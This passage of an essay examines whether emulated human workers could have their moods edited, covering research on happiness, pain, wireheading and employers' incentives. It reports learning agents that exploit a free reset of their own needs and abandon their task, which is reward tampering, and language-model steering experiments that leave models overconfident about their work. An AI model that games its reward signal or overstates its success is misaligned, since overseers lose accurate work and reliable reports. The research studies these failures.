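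One way around this would be to edit the expectations. An agent that always expects the worst is pleasantly surprised at every step, but Daswani and Leike point out that if its estimates never change, it won't act sensibly. Restarting a copy from the same backup each morning would keep it from building up a tolerance and from learning to expect the bonus.

The evidence that happiness is prediction error is weak. Daswani and Leike tested their definition on 17,658 people who had played a gambling game on their phones and rated their happiness every few rounds. Its predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.56 on average. A model in which happiness is recent reward did about as well, at 0.59. Daswani and Leike call the comparison inconclusive. They also admit that their definition doesn't explain why people have different set points, and suggest that levels of neuromodulators might move the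 baseline.

The twin studies found lasting differences in mood between people, which supports the idea of a baseline. The simplest correction is to add a baseline term *b*, making happiness *H* + *b*. If this is roughly right, increasing the worker's rewards would not help, and the edit has to change *b*, her baseline mood. This might also avoid the dawdling problem, since *b* need not be part of the reward that guides her choices. It would become part of that reward if she noticed that she felt better while the task lasted and cared about that.

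### Agents that learn faster when dissatisfied

A worker who hasn't found the best way to do her job needs a reason to look for it, and dissatisfaction is a common one. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, simulated agents that searched for food in a seven-by-seven grid with walls, poison and traps. Food gave a reward of +1, poison −1 and an empty square 0. The standard agent learned from these rewards alone, while a comparing agent learned from *r* − *ρ*, where *r* is the reward and *ρ* is an aspiration level. With *ρ* set to 0.9, an empty square counted as −0.9 and food as +0.1.

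Over 2,500 steps, the comparing agent collected an average of 2,097 points of the original reward, against 1,322 for the standard agent. The comparing agent did better because it soon gave a negative value to every empty square it had visited, while unvisited squares still had a value of zero, so it kept moving to new ones. The standard agent valued all empty squares at zero and wandered until it happened to reach the food.

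Dubey and colleagues also built an agent that habituates, by subtracting the reward it has come to expect. Habituation helped only slightly in the first grid, but more when the food moved every 1,250 steps. Over 5,000 steps, the standard agent scored 840, the habituating agent 1,483, the comparing agent 2,669, and an agent that did both 2,846. After the food moved, the standard agent took a long time to stop valuing the old spot, while the dissatisfied agents stopped much sooner.

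An agent with too much dissatisfaction (*ρ* set too high) put a very low value on everywhere it went and learned a worse route. With *ρ* at −0.1, every empty square gives a small pleasure, and Dubey and colleagues expect such an agent would probably never find the food. The most successful agents were moderately unhappy, if an agent's happiness is the adjusted reward it learns from. The researchers acknowledge that this is a very simple definition.

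These results are consistent with the derivation. Subtracting the same *ρ* from every reward doesn't change the best policy, but an agent that is still learning hasn't found that policy yet. These agents all began by valuing every square at zero, and the aspiration level lowered the rewards without lowering those starting values. An agent could get the same effect with no negative feelings about empty squares by learning from the original rewards and starting with an expectation of *ρ*/(1 − *g*) for every square, which is 9 when *ρ* and *g* are both 0.9. It would then make the same corrections to its estimates, and the same moves, as the comparing agent.

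So an explorer has to expect more from places it hasn't tried, but it doesn't have to feel bad where it is. Pearce could accept this, but it means that raising mood alone may not be enough. Suppose a lawyer's usual way of drafting is worth 20 to her, and she thinks an untried method is worth 30. Raising her mood by 5 per step soon makes the usual method worth 70. If she still thinks the new one is worth 30, she will stick with what she knows. This effect might fade, since people can often work out that they would feel better doing other things too, but an engineer would do well to check. By Daswani and Leike's definition, the cheerful explorer is also no better off than the gloomy one, because its disappointments are just as large. It is better off only if felt tone has its own baseline.

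Bruce Charlton, an evolutionary psychiatrist whom Power interviewed, made a similar point about whole societies. He thought a society of perfectly happy people would probably lose out to one that kept its citizens somewhat less happy and very driven. Pearce answered that high mood goes with assertiveness and motivation, while depression goes with submission. Charlton granted that happy people are often driven, but still expected the second society to win. The simulations slightly support his view, though they apply more to agents that don't yet know where the food is than to experienced workers.

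### Pain that people can't switch off

Gwern argues that a useful pain signal has to be hard to override. A brain plans with quick predictions that may be wrong, and the consequences of a bad plan, such as a crippling injury or death, often come too late to learn from. Pain forces the brain to take the state of the body into account before then. A person who could dismiss pain would do so whenever a plan seemed good enough, even if the plan was bad.

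The best evidence on this question comes from a failed invention. The surgeon Paul Brand spent years developing gloves and socks that measured heat and pressure, to warn people who could no longer feel pain because of leprosy or diabetes. Patients ignored the warnings because stopping was inconvenient and the harm would come later. When the developers added electric shocks, Brand saw patients turn the system off, do the dangerous thing and turn it on again.

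People born without pain face the same problem without any device. They may run on a broken leg, or move in a slightly wrong way for years until their joints are ruined. Even lying still damages the skin if nothing prompts a person to turn over. Gwern says the unnoticed injuries and poor planning are ultimately fatal. People with milder conditions do better. Members of the Marsili family, who have a rare mutation, feel pain only briefly. They have broken bones and scars, but they avoid the worst injuries. Jo Cameron, with her burns and ruined hip, is another intermediate case. Brief pain may give much of the protection of longer pain, though two families are limited evidence.

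People can also feel pain without minding it. Patients who receive morphine after a pain has started sometimes report that it is as intense as ever but no longer bothers them. People with a condition called pain asymbolia also feel pain without minding it, and they maim and even kill themselves. Minding pain seems to be what protects people, and it is also what makes pain bad, so an edit that removed the suffering might remove the protection too.

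Another argument for keeping negative feelings concerns the pleasure of relief. Schubert pointed out that if repairing an injury were rewarding, an agent would injure itself to get the reward. A Hacker News commenter gave an example using a scale from 0 to 2. A burn might take someone from 1 to 0 and relief might then take them to 2, so they would burn themselves repeatedly. The commenter concluded that only negative values can prevent this.

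The arithmetic doesn't support that conclusion. With *g* = 0.9, the burn and the relief are together worth 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, while two ordinary steps are worth 1.9. On the original scale from −1 to 1, the totals are −0.1 and 0, so the burn is worse by 0.1 on both scales. If the relief were half a point stronger, the burn would be better by 0.35 on both. The result depends on the size of the relief compared with the injury, and moving zero doesn't change it. Another commenter noted that some people with an ordinary sense of pain do harm themselves for the relief that follows.

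Brand's patients show that a warning must be hard to ignore, but not that it must hurt. Bostrom told Power that if people removed the pain of touching a hot stove, they would need some other system to pull the hand away quickly. A glove that jerked the hand back, and that the wearer could not turn off, might have protected the patients without pain. Emulations need such protection less than people do, because a virtual stove can't damage a virtual hand. Bodily pain is therefore the easiest kind for them to give up.

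Reflexes are less useful for handling mistakes at work. Someone who touches a hot stove should always pull away, but no single response fits every feeling of having misread a contract. Bostrom called the problem of psychological pain "much more complex" and said that anyone who removed it would have to adjust other parts of our psychology to keep us motivated.

Gwern extends the argument to mental fatigue. The psychologist Robert Kurzban and colleagues theorise that prolonged concentration feels unpleasant because the feeling roughly tracks the value of the other things a person could be doing. People who take amphetamines to avoid this feeling sometimes end up alphabetising their bookcases. The endurance cyclist Jure Robič rode for thousands of kilometres through elaborate hallucinations, and eventually died while cycling. A worker who felt no boredom could similarly spend a whole subjective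 day perfecting a footnote. A manager who sets the tasks and deadlines could supply some of the missing judgement.

Pearce argues that a smaller pleasure can guide action as pain does. Gwern imagines a mind that enjoys running across burning sand towards water, because running is the best plan, and asks what happens if the water isn't there. Pearce could reply that the runner's pleasure should then drop sharply. But it is unclear whether a drop from wonderful to pleasant would interrupt her as reliably as pain does. As Power says, nobody yet knows whether rewards alone can keep people away from hot stoves.

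Pearce has some evidence that high mood and good functioning can go together. Raised dopamine tends to strengthen motivation and widen the range of things that seem worth doing. Some people have high mood set points without being manic. In the early 1950s, tuberculosis patients who took iproniazid became unusually cheerful, and according to Pearce they did not develop a tolerance to this effect. But mania is the closest natural example of the failure that a mood edit needs to avoid. Pearce describes how its euphoria can come with racing thoughts, reckless spending and delusions. Someone in that state finds it hard to believe that anything is wrong, because "everything feels utterly right".

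### Keeping the sense of failure

Researchers can already test something like this in language models, whose internal states they can edit directly. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) searched Qwen3-8B, a small open model, for an internal signal of being on the right track. They generated 300 conversations in which a player has to guess a hidden rule for rewriting paragraphs, such as "include a dash". They compared the model's internal activity just before and just after the player's text satisfied the rule. The average difference gave them a direction along which they could push the activity up or down.

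Pushing it up made the model less likely to stop and correct itself on competition maths problems, and more likely to say its answer would be right. Pushing it down had the opposite effects. In programming tasks, pushing it up led to shorter solutions with fewer explanatory comments. The push contained no information about the quality of the work, so it gave the model no grounds for the added confidence.

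Jiang and colleagues also found that an acquired preference can raise a model's confidence. They trained 50 versions of the model to pick one arbitrary word, such as "grapefruit", from a list. The preferred word then scored highest on the axis in 36% of trials, up from 21%. When the researchers told 20 of these models to use their favourite word in variable names, the models explained their code less, although the word had nothing to do with the problem. An emulation edited to love contracts might likewise become too sure of the ones she drafts. This is only an analogy, because the axis measures expected success and not enjoyment. Most of the experiments also used one small model.

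Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) report a more direct overlap with mood in *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*. They trained several models on mazes made of emotionally neutral symbols, rewarding some routes and punishing others, and extracted one direction for reward and another for punishment. The punishment direction aligned with negative emotion concepts. Pushing a model along it produced gloomy self-reports, uncertainty, refusals and excessive backtracking, and the reward direction had roughly the opposite effect. Both effects appeared in models that had never seen the mazes. Han and colleagues interpret the axis as the model's estimate of how well it is doing relative to its goals, and do not claim that it feels anything. If a single signal carries both the apparent mood and the estimate of success, turning it up will make a failing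 model act as though it were succeeding.

Findings like these led researchers in 2026 to propose two requirements for any edit meant to improve functional wellbeing, meaning behaviour and internal states that work like welfare whether or not the model feels anything. The edit should improve many signs of wellbeing together, not merely stop the model from complaining. It must also preserve the model's ability to tell whether it is succeeding or failing. It should reduce overreactions to failure, such as refusing harmless requests or losing confidence in correct answers. The two requirements may conflict, because changing the internal signal directly affects behaviour the most but also carries the greatest risk of corrupting the model's ability to recognise failure. Training a model to believe that setbacks are survivable might be safer, but this hasn't been tested.

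The second requirement applies equally well to emulations, and it would be easier to check in them than in people. A researcher could give an edited and an unedited copy of the lawyer the same contracts, with errors planted in them. The edit passes for that kind of work if the edited copy has a better day and catches as many errors as the unedited one. It fails if she feels better because she no longer notices the errors, even though she may sincerely report feeling better.

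## Would workers who can switch on pleasure stop wanting anything else?

*Wireheading* means stimulating the brain's reward system directly, without the events that normally trigger it. The name comes from experiments with wires in the brain, but anyone with access to an emulation's file could do the same by changing the relevant numbers. The usual fear is that a worker who could do this to herself would never work again.

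### Three edits that get the same name

People use "wireheading" to mean at least three edits, which affect choices differently. Suppose a lawyer's feelings can go no higher than 10. The table gives invented values for how good three activities feel to her before and after each edit.

| | Before | Constant maximum pleasure | Set point raised by 3 | Extra pleasure of 5 for each contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
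| Seeing a friend | 6 | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| Drafting a contract | 2 | 10 | 5 | 7 |
| Doing nothing | 0 | 10 | 3 | 0 |

A worker who always feels maximum pleasure has no hedonic reason to do one thing rather than another, so if she still works, something other than pleasure must be motivating her. Raising her hedonic set point instead keeps all her preferences, as Pearce's gradients of well-being are meant to do. This hardly counts as wireheading, because her pleasure still depends on events in the usual way.

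Rewarding her with pleasure for each contract does change her preferences, and she now drafts contracts when she would otherwise have seen her friend. An employer who controlled the rewards could use them to direct her. If she controls them herself, she has little reason to draft a contract, because in the hour it takes she can press a button many times and get 5 points each time.

### Rats and patients with a button

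The psychologist James Olds discovered the effect by accident, when an electrode missed its target in a rat's brain. He gave the rat a mild shock through the electrode whenever it went to one corner of a box, and it kept going back. In an account reprinted in *James Olds* (Thompson 1999), Olds describes steering the rat to almost any spot in the box by giving it a small shock for each step in the right direction. After 24 hours without food, the rat ran down the arm of a maze towards a meal, but it stopped halfway, where the shocks came, and never went on to eat.

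Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, let 15 rats stimulate their own brains by pressing a lever. Each day the lever worked for three hours and did nothing for the next half hour. SimpleStudy's *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation* gives the results by electrode site. Four rats with electrodes in the septal area, near the middle of the brain, pressed in 75% to 92% of half-minute periods while the lever worked, and in 6% to 21% after the current went off. Two rats with electrodes elsewhere never pressed while the lever worked, but pressed in 21% to 31% of the periods when it did nothing, which suggests they disliked the stimulation. Some of Olds's later rats pressed for 24 hours without rest, at up to 5,000 presses an hour, according to Macmillan's *Lever pressing for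 electrical stimulation to the brain*.

These rats neglected their food but kept working, because each press of the lever gave them only a brief pulse of current. The experiments therefore show how animals behave when they have to work for stimulation, and reveal little about constant pleasure, which no rat received. Olds cut the current to the first rat tested with a lever after half an hour, and it pressed about seven more times before going to sleep.

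In 1970 the psychiatrist Robert Heath gave a similar button to a depressed 24-year-old man known as patient B-19, in a now notorious experiment. One aim was to make him heterosexual. HuffPost reports that he had electrodes at nine sites deep in his brain. Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain* reports that he pressed the button some 1,500 times in one three-hour session, about once every seven seconds, and protested vigorously when it ended.

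The closest case to the popular fear is a woman whom doctors described in 1986. She had an electrode in her thalamus to relieve chronic pain and could adjust the current herself. Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?* reports that she found the stimulation erotic at nearly full power and spent whole days on it. Over two years she lost interest in her husband and children, often neglected to wash, and repeatedly gave herself an irregular heartbeat. She also developed an open sore on the finger she used to adjust the current.

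A 33-year-old German man behaved differently. He had electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, part of the reward system, to treat severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety. While resetting his stimulator, the neurologist Matthis Synofzik tried several voltages and asked him to rate his happiness and anxiety out of 10. At 1 volt he rated his happiness at about 2 and his anxiety at 8. At 2 volts the ratings were 3 and 6, and at 4 volts they were 10 and 0. At 5 volts he called the feeling "fantastic but a bit too much", and his anxiety rose to 7.

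They settled on 3 volts. The next day he asked to be "a little happier" for the coming weeks, and Synofzik refused. In a 2012 article about the case, Synofzik and two colleagues argued that patients don't choose the settings of their pacemakers either. They didn't think raising someone's happiness this way was necessarily unethical, but objected that nobody had shown it to be beneficial and that it was expensive. According to Nautilus, the device and surgery cost $70,000 to $120,000. An emulation would avoid most of that cost, but the lack of evidence would still matter.

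This man had felt the maximum and asked for only a little more than the normal setting. That is mildly encouraging, but he is one patient, and he later stopped coming to check-ups, so nobody knows what he would have chosen after a year. His current also ran continuously, and he had to persuade a doctor to change it, whereas the woman with the thalamic electrode could give herself another burst whenever she liked.

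### Wanting without liking

Olds came to doubt that the rats and patients pressed because it felt good, and in his last publication he called this an unanswered question. Berridge and Kringelbach (2015), in *Pleasure systems in the brain*, reread the reports and concluded that most "pleasure electrodes" probably caused wanting without much liking. Heath wrote that B-19 had "feelings of pleasure", but never quoted him as saying that the stimulation felt good. The stimulation made B-19 want sex more and did not substitute for it.

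A missing quotation is weak evidence, since Heath may not have recorded one, but the animal experiments are stronger. Rats, like newborn babies, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, so researchers can measure an animal's reaction to a taste separately from the effort it makes to get it. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, Kent Berridge recalls expecting the two to go together, because most neuroscientists in the 1980s thought dopamine produced pleasure.

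Rats can like a reward without wanting it. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, report that after researchers destroyed 98% to 99% of the dopamine in the relevant parts of rats' brains, the rats never ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord. But when someone put a sugar solution in their mouths, they licked their lips as much as normal rats do. An emulation edited in this way might enjoy whatever came to it and do nothing to get more.

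Other experiments did the opposite, increasing wanting without increasing liking. In 1991 Berridge and Elliot Valenstein stimulated rats' lateral hypothalamus, a classic site for self-stimulation. The rats ate at least four times as much as usual but showed no more liking for sweet tastes, and if anything reacted with more disgust. A drug's effect also depends on where it is injected. The opioid injections that make sugar seem tastier to a rat halve its signs of liking when given further back in the nucleus accumbens, but leave the rat just as eager to eat. An engineer who boosted the right receptors in the wrong cells could therefore make a worker want something more while enjoying it less.

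In *Wanting what hurts*, Nguyen and Berridge (2025) modified cells in rats' amygdalas so that laser light would activate them, then switched on the laser whenever a rat came within two centimetres of an electrified rod. Ordinary rats touched the rod a few times, kicked bedding at it and then kept away, averaging fewer than two shocks a day. Rats with the modified cells averaged about 14. They also climbed over a barrier to reach the rod, and took shocks after about ten to twelve crossings in a 20-minute session. Contacts fell by more than three-quarters when the researchers turned the laser off, and rose again when they turned it back on.

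About 40% of these rats would not work for the light alone, yet they sought out the rod almost as eagerly as the others, so pleasure from the light probably doesn't explain why they put up with the shocks. The craving can also be attached to a particular target. In an earlier experiment, rats that received the same kind of stimulation with sugar pursued sugar and ignored cocaine, while rats that received it with cocaine did the reverse.

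Berridge and Kringelbach acknowledge that a rat's face is not a direct measure of the pleasure it feels, but evidence from humans supports the same conclusion. People with Parkinson's disease, who have lost much of their dopamine, still rate sweet tastes as highly as other people do. Cocaine users given one button for salt water and another for a dose of cocaine too small to feel pressed the cocaine button more, yet insisted that both buttons were worthless and that they had tried them equally. In a German trial of electrodes in the nucleus accumbens, one patient noticed no change but suddenly planned a visit to Cologne Cathedral and went the next day.

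Berridge and Kringelbach leave open the possibility that some electrodes do cause real pleasure, and the woman with the thalamic electrode may be an example, but lever-pressing alone can't show that someone feels pleasure. If an engineer made an emulated lawyer crave contracts, she might skip her breaks, work all night and protest if someone took them away, without enjoying any of the work. She might even say she loved it, because people may mistake strong wanting for pleasure. Constant craving could also be unpleasant in itself. Berridge and Kringelbach compare it to the punishment of Tantalus, whose food and drink were always just out of reach.

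Pearce argues that lasting happiness and achievement are compatible, and he calls the familiar pictures of lever-pressing rats "deceptive" for suggesting otherwise. But the part of his case that rests on raised dopamine is weaker if dopamine mainly drives wanting, because a person with raised dopamine may then be highly motivated without being happy.

### Pleasures that run out

One possible safeguard is to give workers pleasures that satisfy them, as water satisfies thirst. If a button only relieved existing needs, pressing it again would do little, so a sensible worker would press it once and return to work.

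Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tried something similar with simple learning agents in a grid world. An agent had 640 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, for a reward of up to 1 that shrank with delay. It also had three needs, which grew over time: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Metoyer defined the agent's total drive *D* as the sum of the squares of the three needs, and rewarded each step by however much *D* fell. Over *n* steps, the satisfaction adds up to

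(*D*₀ − *D*₁) + (*D*₁ − *D*₂) + … + (*D*ₙ₋₁ − *D*ₙ) = *D*₀ − *D*ₙ

Each need began at 0.5, so *D*₀ was 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. Since *D* can't be negative, no agent could get more than 0.75 of satisfaction from an episode.

Some agents also had a free action that reset all their needs to zero. The best plan was to use it once or twice and still finish the task, which was worth at least 1.46 on every layout Metoyer checked. Agents learned the task in 71 of 80 training runs without the reset, but in only 2 of 80 with it. In a second task, the reset cut successes from 20 out of 20 to none.

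These agents used the reset on only 6% to 27% of their steps, depending on the settings, while an agent choosing at random would use it on 14%. They spent most of their time wandering. They picked up the key in at least 73% of episodes but opened the door in no more than 17%, and their needs stayed low throughout. Metoyer's untested explanation is that an agent with a free reset gets nearly all the available satisfaction by acting almost at random. That would leave it little to learn from, and the frequent small reliefs would obscure the rare reward for reaching the goal.

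The satisfaction signal helped when agents couldn't tamper with it. In one comparison, 11 of 20 runs succeeded with the task reward alone, 20 of 20 with the satisfaction signal added, and 1 of 20 when agents had the signal and could also use the reset without penalty. A penalty of 0.01 per reset raised that to 3 of 20, and a penalty of 0.1 restored it to 20 of 20. Metoyer had predicted that agents would keep tampering at the higher penalty.

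Rewarding particular actions caused trouble even without the reset. When the needs grew at the fastest rate, 9 of 10 agents in the first task kept picking up the key and dropping it, because each pick-up relieved a need. Their other two needs stayed close to the maximum, so they got less reward than if they had finished the task. In the second task, this habit appeared early in training and then faded. Similarly, a lawyer who felt a burst of pleasure at every signature might split one contract into ten to sign more often.

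Metoyer used one learning method and two small tasks, and the agents began with no skills. Most of the agents that failed had never learned the task. Of the 77 that reached the goal and later failed, only 7 had partly learned the task first. The results therefore apply more to a trainee who can press the button without penalty than to a copy of an experienced lawyer. They suggest that limiting how much pleasure a button can give is not enough, but that adding a modest penalty or delay to each press might be.

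### Would competition weed out the idle?

Pearce instead answers the fear of idle bliss by arguing that wireheads would not want to raise children, so natural selection would work against them. Selection against idle emulations would be much stronger. Nobody would pay to copy a worker who did nothing, and an idle worker with subsistence savings would soon be unable to pay for her own hardware.

A simple model supports this. Suppose that each month a fraction *m* of busy workers switch to idle bliss and a fraction *d* of the idle run out of money and stop running, while copies of busy workers keep the total population constant. The idle share *s* settles where *m*(1 − *s*) = *ds*, which gives

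*s* = *m*/(*m* + *d*)

If each month 1% of workers quit to use the pleasure button and half of the idle run out of money, about 2% of the population is idle at any time. Employers would then reduce *m*, the monthly rate of quitting, by copying people who had declined to use the button.

Idle workers could last much longer if they retired to a thousandth of normal speed. If only 1% of them stopped running each month, half of all emulations would be idle. But each would live through a thousandth as much subjective time as a working emulation, so the idle would have only about 0.1% of the population's experience. Pearce's conclusion holds up well in this case, unless someone subsidised idle bliss at full speed.

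However, the argument only counts against bliss that stops people working. Suppose three copies of the lawyer draft equally good contracts at the same speed and cost. One feels wonderful, one feels nothing much, and one is miserable but craves the work as Nguyen and Berridge's rats craved the rod. An employer choosing which to copy based on output would have no reason to prefer the first. Pearce hopes for descendants who are "serenely well-motivated". Such workers could survive competition, but they would have an advantage over the miserable copy only if serenity made them more productive.

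## Which moods would employers choose if they controlled the settings?

Employers would copy whichever lawyer drafted better contracts, the one who feels wonderful or the miserable one, even if the difference were slight. Bostrom generalised this into an argument that the feelings of a whole emulated workforce would depend on which moods were most profitable.

### Mood as a business decision

The argument has three premises:

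1. Hedonic tone is easy to adjust in software, so an emulation's mood does not follow from its living conditions. Somebody chooses it.
2. In an unregulated economy with many competing powers, the owners of capital make that choice.
3. Owners choose whatever brings the highest return on the money they have invested in their workers.

Emulated workers would therefore feel whatever makes them most productive in their jobs. The premises don't determine whether those feelings would be pleasant, and Bostrom leaves the question open.

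Mood editing may turn out to be much harder than he assumes, but the argument may hold anyway. An employer who could not edit minds at all could still choose which of 1,000 scanned people to copy, and those people would differ in temperament. If gloomy people earned more per hour of hardware, an employer who copied the highest earners would end up with a gloomy workforce, even without knowing that mood mattered.

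Giving workers control of their own settings would also change less than one might expect. Suppose a worker picks a cheerful mood that slows her down. On a subsistence wage she has almost nothing to cover the lost earnings, so she must soon change the setting back or stop running. She might also sign away control of the settings. A commenter in *Superintelligence 18* thought that emulations facing starvation would accept extensive changes to their minds in return for little more than a promise that they wouldn't be left in abject pain. As with low wages, an employer would need only a few people to accept.

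The premise about motives is the weakest. People spend money on things other than growth, and some owners would presumably give up a little profit to have happy workers. Whether those workers would remain a large part of the population depends on how much profit their owners gave up and how fast less generous owners grew.

Different jobs may also call for different moods. Suppose 70% of emulations do jobs that go best at a mood of −2, where zero is neutral, and 30% do jobs that go best at +4. If employers matched moods to jobs, the average mood would be slightly bad (0.7 × −2 + 0.3 × 4 = −0.2), though 30% of emulations would feel very good. If the shares were 60% and 40%, the average would be +0.4. So predicting the average mood requires knowing how many emulations do each job, as well as which mood suits it best.

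### Would the most productive mood be pleasant?

Surveys of people today give some grounds for hope that employers would choose happy moods. In worldwide surveys that Bostrom cites, most people call themselves "quite happy" or "very happy", and the average is 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4. He considers the inference that moderate happiness has been useful to human minds, so something similar may be useful to human-like minds in future. He does not infer that emulations would be content just because human minds tend towards contentment, since owners could edit that tendency out.

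He thinks this is weak, because a disposition that helped hunter-gatherers may not help a modified emulation in a virtual office. The two kinds of usefulness also differ, since evolution favoured moods that led to more surviving children, while an employer wants more contracts per hour.

Bostrom raises the possibility that cheerfulness helped our ancestors mainly as a signal. A cheerful person seems healthy, well liked and confident of continued good fortune, which may have made cheerful people more popular. If so, natural selection could have made humans more cheerful than is efficient for practical work, and the future of cheerfulness would depend on whether it kept working as a signal.

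Cheerfulness would probably be a less useful signal among emulations. An employer with records of how a million copies performed does not need to judge the next one by her smile. Once anyone with access to the file can set the mood, cheerfulness is also weak evidence of how a worker's life is going. Customers and colleagues might still enjoy cheerful company, so receptionists and nurses could keep their good moods. But an employer might get the same effect by editing only the face and voice, without changing what the worker feels.

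Bostrom then asks what would follow if "glad souls dissipate more energy than glum ones". Joyful people may be more prone to creative leaps and flights of fancy, which employers might not want from most workers. The best attitude for most jobs might be a sullen or anxious determination to finish the task without mistakes. For example, a proofreader who dreads missing an error might catch more of them than one who is enjoying the text.

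Carl Shulman argued in a 2012 post, which Knutsson (2017) examines, that a joule of energy could produce as much pleasure as pain. If he is right, happy workers need not use more electricity than unhappy ones. But this does not show whether pleasure or pain would get more proofreading out of a brain copied from a human.

Bostrom thinks an emulation economy could be close to paradise if "joyful eagerness" is the best state for most jobs. Effort and pleasure can coincide, as when someone loses track of time over a good puzzle. But he claims only that nobody knows which mood employers would choose. He thinks this uncertainty justifies concern, because the bad outcome could be far worse than historical poverty and would use up resources that could have supported something much better. His argument is a reason to examine the evidence on mood and work closely, but not an estimate of how likely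 workers are to be miserable.

Hanson expects even poor emulations to have luxurious surroundings, but a commenter in *Superintelligence 18* replied that workers who cared about luxury would lose out to workers who were indifferent to it and gave the job their full attention. Even if a view of a lagoon costs an employer almost nothing to provide, the time a worker spends looking at it might be expensive.

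### What a 2% difference in output would do

Suppose a copy costs 100 to run for one round of work and earns 100 in her most productive mood. If a more pleasant mood reduces her output by 2%, she earns only 98 and runs at a loss of 2. An owner can cover the loss with other income, but otherwise has to run fewer copies.

Now suppose two lineages of copies start at the same size, and the owner of each spends everything the copies earn on running copies in the next round. If the kinder mood costs a fraction *c* of output, then after *t* rounds the kinder lineage's size relative to its rival's is

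(1 − *c*)ᵗ

With *c* = 0.02, the kinder lineage falls to half the size of its rival after about 34 rounds and to about 13% after 100. If cheaper hardware let both lineages grow by an extra 10% a round, the ratio would be the same, because the extra growth multiplies both sizes equally. But the number of well-treated workers would grow even as their share shrank. After 100 rounds, the kinder lineage would be about 1,800 times its original size and its rival about 13,800 times.

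The same arithmetic favours kinder moods if misery lowers output. If a kinder mood raises output by 2%, its lineage will be about seven times as large as the other after 100 rounds. If the mood has no effect on output, the lineages stay equal in size, and an owner can choose the kinder mood without falling behind competitors.

A hundred rounds might take two years if they happen weekly, or a century if they happen yearly. According to *Book Review*, Hanson thinks an emulation economy might double every month or even faster, and that the whole era might last only a year or two of calendar time. Even then, a 2% loss would have time to matter if rounds were weekly. The economist Bryan Caplan replies in a 2016 Econlib post that political, technological and other bottlenecks will stop the world economy from ever doubling even in a year. People would have decades to notice the problem and respond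 if rounds were yearly.

Much also depends on how far the kind mood is from the most productive one. If output changes smoothly with mood, a small shift away from the most productive mood reduces output very little. For example, a worker whose mood is *d* points away from it might lose 0.5 × *d*² percent of her output.

| Distance from the most productive mood | Output lost | Size relative to rival after 100 rounds |
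|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125% | 88% |
| 1 | 0.5% | 61% |
| 2 | 2% | 13% |
| 5 | 12.5% | 0.0002% |

If the most productive mood for drafting contracts is −0.5, an owner who raises workers to neutral loses 0.125% of output. If it is −5, the owner loses 12.5%, and the lineage practically disappears. The curve behind these figures is invented, but any smooth peak is nearly flat at the top, so owners facing competition can make small improvements in mood much more readily than large ones.

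The model also assumes that both owners reinvest everything. If the harsher owner spends 3% of earnings on yachts, and the kinder one gives up only the 2% that kindness costs, the kinder lineage is about 2.8 times as large after 100 rounds. Selection works against all spending that does not produce growth, whether it goes to yachts or to keeping workers happy.

A patient owner could even run workers at the most productive mood while the economy expanded and switch to the kinder one when growth slowed. The 2% would then reduce the owner's market share only slightly, but many workers would have had bad lives before the switch, and later owners would have to keep the promise to make it.

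Hanson estimates that wages would fall to within about a factor of four of running costs, which also leaves some room for moods that lower a worker's earnings. At the top of that range, a worker who costs 100 to run earns 400, so she can easily afford a mood that reduces this to 392.

### Permanent stimulants or ordinary human habits?

Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who wrote *Book Review*, expects employers to choose edits that improve concentration. Drugs such as Adderall already do this, and their main drawbacks are addiction and damage to health, which matter little for an emulation that has backups and no body. Alexander therefore sees no reason why employers would not keep all their workers on a precisely targeted version all the time. The workers would have no leisure and would be unable to let their minds drift. He mentions a song about an emulation that drafts contracts and begins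 to wonder about philosophy on the job. In his version, the employer raises the dose instead of deleting the emulation.

Alexander also worries that employers might control their workers' reward centres. Hanson expects little slavery among emulations, because the rule of law would be strong, slaves are less productive than free workers, and subsistence wages are so low that enslaving anyone would save little. Alexander thinks that having someone else control one's reward centre is more abject than slavery. It would also weaken Hanson's point about productivity, since a worker who gets pleasure only for contracts has no reason to slack off as a slave might. With both edits, workers might never think, or want to think, about anything except their current task.

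These workers might feel wonderful, since an employer who rewards work with pleasure has to provide some, unless it turns out that people will keep working for a reward they want but don't enjoy. Alexander concedes that liberal use of the pleasure switch would move the world some way towards "hedonium", a hypothetical kind of matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. He objects mainly to what such workers would have lost.

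In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson replied that Alexander underestimates how useful ordinary human behaviour is. People rest, daydream and fall in love because these habits helped their ancestors compete, so it makes more sense to repair and repurpose them than to discard them. Breaks raise productivity, and the effect does not seem to depend much on motivation. A wandering mind can find hidden problems and opportunities. People who attend only to the immediate task often lose out to colleagues who build relationships and handle office politics, and love and sex can help to maintain those relationships. Hanson cites Alexander himself, who has a demanding full-time job and also writes long, careful essays, and doubts that drugs to suppress sex and daydreaming would make him substantially more productive.

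The case for breaks is the easiest to check. *Book Review* quotes Hanson's figures, on which mental fatigue lowers performance by about 0.1% a minute and rest restores it by about 1% a minute. If these rates held all day, someone who worked eight hours straight would end at 52% of full performance and average 76%. Someone who rested for six minutes after every hour of work would average 97% while working, or about 88% counting the breaks.

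But for some jobs, copying makes breaks unnecessary. A surgeon who does not need to remember her last operation can work until she starts to tire, and then her employer can delete her and load the same well-rested copy again. With a fresh copy every hour, output averages 97% without any rest. This weakens Hanson's claim that competition would keep breaks, though it still gives the employer a reason to want workers who feel rested. A lawyer in a long negotiation would still need breaks, because a reset would erase what she had learned.

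Daydreaming, similarly, helps an employer only if the worker can use what she notices, and a copy that exists for an hour to draft one clause cannot do much with a new business idea. Office politics is also a poor example, because winning a promotion helps the winner, but an employer who controls both candidates gains little from the contest. The employer might edit out the urge to compete if it wasted time. Friendship and trust are more likely to survive, because they help a team work together.

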